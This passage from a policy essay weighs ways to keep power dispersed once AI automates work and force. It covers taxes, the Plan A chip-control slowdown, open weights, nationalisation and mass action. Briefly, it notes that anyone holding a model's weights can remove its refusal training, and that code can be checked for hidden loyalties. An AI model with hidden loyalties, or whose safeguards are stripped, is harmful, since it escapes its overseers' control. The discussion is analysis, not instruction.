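*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) goes further in favour of concentration. It argues that rulers have behaved badly largely because they feared rivals, were short of resources or were misinformed by flatterers. On this view, someone with complete security and an honest superintelligent adviser would have none of these problems and would probably become a better person over time. The post puts the chance of a good outcome under a single ruler at 90–99%. It compares widely shared AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because its owners could use it to invent new weapons or build stronger AI. It adds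 that preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway.

The post admits that these percentages are guesses, and no historical case could test them because no ruler has ever been completely secure. Even if most candidates would rule well, nobody could remove one who didn't. The post makes a stronger case against unlimited access to future AI than for a single ruler, and it accepts that sharing today's less powerful systems would probably make the world safer.

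It is uncertain whether AI will favour attack over defence. Some writers argue that the balance between the two rarely changes, noting that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without making computer networks indefensible. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that changes in territory are a better long-run measure of the balance than deaths in battle, and that the most powerful states have historically controlled more and more land. That trend has at least paused, as the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

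The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* denies that there is a single balance between offense and defense. This seems right because encryption makes messages easy to protect, while nuclear missiles remain very hard to stop. An armed citizenry might therefore hold weapons that can destroy a tank or a radar station but not weapons that can kill a city's population, although AI that can design both would make it harder to allow the first kind without the second.

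A defensive advantage also protects whoever already holds power. In the earlier example, if each defending unit counted for two and a half attacking units, the citizens' 8 mobilised units would match an attack by the elite's 20. But if the elite had already seized the data centres, the citizens would be the attackers, and the same advantage would work against them. Strong defences are therefore most useful to a society that disperses power before it builds them.

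### Would foreign rivals punish the arrangement?

*Resilience via fragmented power* notes that concentrating power is often more efficient, which gives people a strong incentive to do it, and that a society that wants to avoid concentration has to accept being less efficient. If this slowed its growth by two percentage points a year, a rival that began at the same size would be twice as large after 35 years, or after seven years if the gap were ten points.

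Poland shows how foreign rivals can exploit dispersed power. Its nobles, perhaps 8% of the population, elected the king, and from the mid-seventeenth century a single member of parliament could block all parliamentary business. Neighbouring powers bribed members to use this veto, and under Russian pressure in 1717 Poland limited its army to 24,000 men. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. Any collective veto over automated production would need protection against the same kind of interference.

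However, a country with a larger economy cannot always dictate to a smaller one. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that even if China's government neglected its own citizens to compete harder, it could not impose its will on the United States, because each could do the other unacceptable damage. A country with nuclear weapons can therefore keep a less efficient arrangement more safely than one without, which would have to rely on allies. But a nuclear deterrent protects whoever governs the country, so it does nothing to stop an elite at home from concentrating wealth and force.

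### What if the majority is the danger?

In the earlier example, if all 80 units of the citizens' force mobilised, they would win with 94% probability at *m* = 2, whether or not their cause was just. In 1832 Georgia gave the Cherokee Nation's land to white residents by lottery, although the Supreme Court ruled that year that the state's laws did not apply there. In 1838 federal soldiers and state militiamen forced the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. Many ordinary Georgians gained property, and armed citizens helped enforce the transfer.

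Economists study such thefts with pillage games, in which any group can rob a weaker one. The economist James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) examines which distributions of wealth could last without legal protection. In a simple example, four people each hold 25 units of wealth, and a group's power equals its wealth. Three of them could rob the fourth and hold about 33 each. But any two of those three could then rob the other, leaving two people with 50 each, neither of whom can rob the other. Anyone who thinks ahead has reason to fear being the next victim, so the first robbery may never happen.

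With three equal owners this protection disappears, since two can rob the third and stop there. This kind of balance is fragile because adding or removing one owner can upset it. It also requires would-be robbers to think two steps ahead, which angry crowds rarely do.

*Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) studies a version in which the larger group wins and wealth only breaks ties. To rob another group, a group needs a majority of the people directly affected, not of the whole society. If a tenth of the population were the target, slightly more than a tenth could take everything from it, as long as everyone else stayed out. Minorities therefore depend on other people's willingness to defend them.

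A central authority can provide that defence. *The Optimal Degree of Centralization* (Zheng 2016) models two regions that can pillage each other and a centre that helps the victim. The centre must take some power from the regions, which makes them less productive, but some centralisation is better than none if this loss is small enough. The centre should be strong enough to help any victim outmatch its attacker, but too weak to defeat all the regions together. If three regions and a centre each had 25 units of power, the centre could rescue any region from another, and the three regions together could still overpower the centre.

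Wealth and force stay dispersed only if people want them to. Sitaker argues that liberal democracy survives only where liberalism is popular, because voters may otherwise choose leaders who promise to take away other people's freedom. Goldstein and Salib have more faith in democratic institutions, which they think will still be able to redistribute peacefully and accommodate people with very different values. That is plausible where courts and elections keep their authority, but a majority that controlled most of the country's force could ignore both.

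Groups without weapons or capital would still depend on those who have them. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* makes this point about animals and digital minds, and it applies equally to children and future generations. The post also warns that many AI systems with different goals might threaten or fight one another, so a society could avoid a dictator and still suffer permanent conflict between factions.

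Fear of losing power can also stop a redistribution that would make everyone richer. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of landowners who could be compensated for their land out of the extra output. They refuse because, without the land, they would lack the power to enforce the compensation. An elite might resist broad ownership for the same reason, even if the majority sincerely promised to leave it rich.

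### Which conditions can policy affect?

| Condition | How demanding it is | What policy could do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system can defeat the rest | Very demanding if AI improves quickly | Limit secret leads, share improvements early, inspect data centres |
| The majority can coordinate | Demanding, since few movements have come near a quarter of the population | Support large independent organisations and reliable communications |
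| Small holdings keep pace | Manageable with a gap of a few points, very hard with 50 | Give citizens new shares every year and tax the largest holdings |
| Defence is not much harder than attack | Mostly a matter of technology | Fund defences and keep the deadliest weapons out of everyone's hands |
| Foreign rivals leave the country alone | Moderate for nuclear powers, severe for small states | Build alliances and agree common limits |
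| The majority respects minorities | Familiar, though many democracies have failed it | Protect courts and give regions and minorities a share of command |

Of these conditions, growth is the one a single government can influence most directly, because it can already tax capital and require companies to issue shares. It would have to act early, since an elite that could not have stopped a levy when it held a fifth of all capital could resist one once it held half.

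The first condition matters more, because a system that could defeat all the others would make everyone's shares and weapons irrelevant. This condition is also largely outside any one country's control. A government that forced its own developers to share their improvements might only help a foreign developer that kept its improvements secret, so the countries with leading AI companies would have to agree to limits and let one another verify compliance.

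Slower AI progress would make several of the conditions easier to meet. It would shrink each new generation's advantage over the last, probably narrow the gap between the fastest-growing fortunes and the rest, and leave more time to develop defences. It would not make the majority more willing to organise or more likely to respect minorities.

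## How could a society get there while people still have leverage?

Someone powerful has to accept policies like these. People can press for them most effectively while employers need their work and governments need their taxes and military service. But at that stage, few people have any reason to demand shares in robots or a say over automated soldiers. The need becomes obvious once machines have taken most of the jobs, and by then employers would lose little from a strike.

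In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They used that leverage to win a 62% pay rise over six years and, a few months later, limits on automation. This was a sensible bargain for people with rent to pay, but it did not make them owners. Their contract runs out in 2030, and what they get after that depends on whether they can still close the ports.

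Leverage may not fall steadily. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar says AI tools might help large numbers of people coordinate faster than ever, and wages might rise for a while. The best opportunity might therefore come partway through automation, when the danger is visible and most people still work, but nobody would know at the time how long that opportunity would last.

Waiting would matter less if an elite could make a binding promise to share power later. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes an essay suggesting that powerful AI could enforce promises that rival governments can't otherwise make believable. AI might also enforce an elite's promises to its citizens. But the elite would have to submit to an AI system it could not reprogram, and it would have little reason to do so once the citizens could no longer threaten it.

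Five routes have supporters, and they differ in whose agreement they need.

| Route | Who must agree | What must happen first | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public stakes | A majority in the legislature | A levy exists before mass unemployment | Owners delay, avoid or repeal it |
| A negotiated slowdown | The United States and China | Both know where the AI chips are | One side cheats, or officials abuse the controls |
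| Wide release of AI | The developers | Defences against misuse exist | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Nationalisation, then distribution | The president, Congress and the courts | The law gives citizens a claim | The government keeps what it took |
| Mass political action | A large movement, and some officials and soldiers | People see the danger early | The movement loses, or wins only jobs and pay |

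### Taxes and public stakes

The least dramatic route is for a legislature to tax AI while most people still work and use the money to build a stake for citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose in *Token Taxes* a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which companies bill for AI. The tax applies where customers use the AI, so a company could not escape it by moving its data centres abroad. This would avoid the problem that made the corporate tax fail in Benzell and Ye's simulation.

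In the forum post *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti, a self-described non-economist, proposes starting even smaller, with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $3, data centres drawing a constant 100 gigawatts, more than America's AI data centres use today, would pay about $2.6 billion a year, or less than $8 for each American.

A tiny levy can still be worth having, because it is easier to raise an existing tax than to create one in a crisis. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, after the country had entered the First World War, and was down to 25% by 1925. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily when they were conscripting everyone else, because voters thought the rich should make a sacrifice too. But a levy on automation would have to grow while the government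 needed ordinary people less and less, whereas the increase by 1918 came when it needed them more, as soldiers.

Gradual laws may also be too slow. If companies had to give a citizens' fund new shares equal to 1% of their existing shares each year, the fund would take about 70 years to own half of every company. Reaching half in ten years would require about 7% a year, which shareholders would fight harder.

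### A negotiated slowdown

Slower AI progress would give legislatures more time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells a year-by-year story of how governments might arrange a slowdown. Its Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. It responds to the fear that the first company to build superintelligence would have the only such systems in the world for some months. Even if those systems obeyed, a handful of people could then use them to take over.

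In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI companies would have fully automated their own research, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records, expecting to find about 98.5% of them, and move these to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them.

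Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability and stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts. Their rules, quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones open to inspection and let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than about fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of five billion H100s, a widely used AI chip. Companies trade permits, which cost around $200,000 per robot. The caps are meant partly to stop one country from outgrowing the other. If the two economies began at the same size and the United States grew by 150% a year while China grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

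Permit fees fund the citizen's dividend. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the government gives most of the fees to American adults, who each receive $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults outside the United States and China get an average of $1,200 a year at first. Astral Codex Ten gives different figures for Americans, starting at $25,000 in 2033.

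The first payment should be believable to anyone who accepts the rest of the scenario. Eighty million permits at $200,000 would raise $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of some 270 million American adults. But the total is around half of today's American GDP, and it depends on a scarcity of permits that the government creates. These numbers also assume the scenario's growth rate of just over 80% a year, while *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts only 30% to 60%.

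Under Plan A, most Americans become rich without owning any robots. The dividend starts about when AI begins to put large numbers of people out of work, and few Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Voters therefore have about four years to make it impossible for a later government to cut the payment, as Alaska's government did with its dividend.

Dispersing AI among companies and countries provides most of the protection against concentrated power. Developers must publish their algorithms, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and outsiders can check how a system was made. Each superpower can still destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. The slowdown is meant to leave time for people who don't control the best AI to react "before they lose their leverage".

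### Objections to Plan A's politics

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, thinks Plan A would replace one concentration of power with another. In criticism quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that states have committed worse oppression than companies, and that the plan would let them tap data-centre networks and shut down most AI training. The plan's inspections are designed to catch a country that breaks the deal, and would do much less to stop a government from using the same tools against its own citizens.

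The AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, or block its products with export controls. Plan A would at least let the public and foreign governments see what the American government sees. One commenter answered that a president who tried this today would lose political support and might lose in court. The commenter has the better argument, because a power that a government must fight for is less dangerous than one it already exercises every day. Letting the public see what regulators do restrains them only while voters or judges can punish them for it.

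It is also unclear why the governments would sign. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan but expects the robot caps to be hardest to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while a limit based on existing numbers would preserve it. Within the United States, Democrats might want low caps to protect jobs, and Republicans might want high ones to create wealth. The review also expects a large loss of jobs around 2031 if governments do nothing, so a cap in 2032 would come too late to soften it.

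TheZvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists ten common objections and is reassured that many come in opposing pairs, such as too fast and too slow. But two of the ten, that America would never agree and that China would never agree, could both be true. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, calls Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox that he does not expect the world to solve the problem of making AI trustworthy in time.

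### Giving everyone the technology

Developers could disperse AI without a treaty or any government's consent by releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and no later government can easily take the copies back. The plan described earlier, to share each small improvement with everyone before making the next one, is a more cautious version of this.

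The main objection to releasing weights is misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove that training with far less computing power than building a new model would take. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives this as its reason for publishing algorithms and training code but not weights. It adds that code is easier to check for hidden loyalties than weights are. A commenter disagreed, because many of the best current methods for examining a model need only its weights. Another suggested giving some weights to universities and independent researchers as a compromise.

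Developers could hold each model back for, say, a year while others prepared defences. That would reduce the risk of misuse but leave the developers permanently a year ahead. Whether that lead was tolerable would depend on how much stronger each generation was than the last.

Free software also does little for people without hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one H100 at $40,000, more than the median wealth of American households headed by someone under 35. In *AI 2040*, companies run 60 million AI agents at twenty times human speed by 2033. A citizen with a free copy of the same model would be roughly like someone with the plans for a factory but no factory. Open release therefore needs a way to share computing power, such as the personal keys that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

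### Nationalise first, distribute later

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post asks why the winner of an election dominated by AI would not simply take over the AI companies if voters disliked them. The commenter argues that the candidate with the simplest solution tends to win, and that a country that once banned alcohol is capable of drastic measures. A government that thought superintelligence was as dangerous as the scenario claims would hardly leave it in private hands.

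The law limits government seizure of private companies more than the comment suggests. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. A president with congressional support could go further, though the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

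Distributing ownership is harder than taking it from the current owners. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, signs at the pits announced that the National Coal Board now managed them "on behalf of the people". The board later closed pits despite fierce opposition from the miners, who had never held shares in it and could not vote out its managers. A government that nationalised AI would be in a much stronger position than the coal board, since it would control the army as well as the machines. If it promised to distribute the machines later, it would face a severe commitment problem, because citizens would have little means of enforcing the promise. Legislators could reduce the danger by putting the shares in citizens' names in the same law that took them from their owners.

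### Mass action before automation is complete

Some people conclude that the public should force a new political settlement soon, because it may never get another chance. Revolts have relied on numbers and defections, but a government with automated forces can replace the machines it loses, and none of them will change sides. If people had only a basic income by then, and the government stopped paying it, they would have no way to restore democracy.

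The risk that people will lose their leverage is a strong argument for acting early, but a weaker one for revolution. Chenoweth found that most campaigns since 2010 have failed, and that armed ones have failed more often. People rarely risk their lives over jobs they haven't lost yet. A revolutionary government would also inherit the same technology as the one it replaced, so the public would need some leverage over the new leaders too.

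Nobody knows when people will lose their leverage, either, because expert forecasts of full automation differ widely. A movement that peaked in 2027 could break up long before then. This is less of a problem for strikes and elections than for an uprising because people can repeat them, provided they ask for ownership and control as well as pay.

### Would an elite act first?

An elite that expected to need workers for only a few more years could make concessions and prepare while it waited, instead of trying to defeat them. In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government dropped a plan to close coal mines when miners began to walk out, because the country did not have enough coal in reserve. It then built up large stocks at power stations. When the miners struck again in 1984, the electricity supply continued, and they lost after a year on strike.

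Owners can also organise against a measure long before it threatens them. In 1976 Sweden's unions, then among the strongest in the world, adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that would have made large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to funds the unions controlled. Business groups campaigned against it for years, and in October 1983 about 75,000 people marched in protest in Stockholm. Parliament created much weaker funds that winter, and they lasted less than a decade.

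A reform slow enough to avoid provoking owners may come too late, and a fast one gives them a reason to resist while they can, perhaps even by backing a coup. One way around this is to split the elite. Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including some of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that are not in the lead. A law that made the leading companies share their technology could therefore win support from their competitors and from rich people whose wealth lies elsewhere. Their support would be most useful early on, before it was clear which of them would end up among the winners.

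### Company offers so far

AI companies have made proposals about ownership but few binding commitments. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI's 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate taxes on lasting returns from AI, and taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI described these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Valenti, the windfall clause of 2020 has mostly gone unused.

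Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI was offering the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $150 per American for every $1 trillion of OpenAI's value. Like the government's shares in Intel, it would belong to the state, and citizens would have a claim on it only if Congress gave them one.

### How would the military half arrive?

No one seems to have published a credible sequence of steps for arming citizens against automated forces. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival to the AI Futures Project's plan in nearly as much depth. That plan doesn't include an armed citizenry. Around 2040, it would give control of the nuclear arsenal to AI systems that have proved trustworthy. Elected leaders would still make policy, but the AI would refuse an order to launch missiles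 as part of a coup.

Shared command of automated forces would be easier to introduce than private drones, because a legislature could attach conditions to each purchase. For example, it could refuse to pay for any system that obeyed a single office, and send its own inspectors to the factory. The legislature would have to start while generals still depended on officers and soldiers who might side with it in a dispute. Regional forces with their own suppliers could follow. Private weapons make the most sense as the last step, if at all, because a population that alarms an elite before it can resist gives that elite a reason to repress it.

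Existing rules require much less. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a second institution's consent. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later 166 countries voted for a nonbinding UN resolution on autonomous weapons. These measures mainly concern war between states. Within the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the army to enforce the law without Congress's approval, but it relies on the threat of prison, which can deter officers but not machines.

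Companies have set their own limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in response, and Anthropic went to court. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement contained similar limits. But those limits are contract terms, which OpenAI and the Pentagon can change without anyone else's consent.
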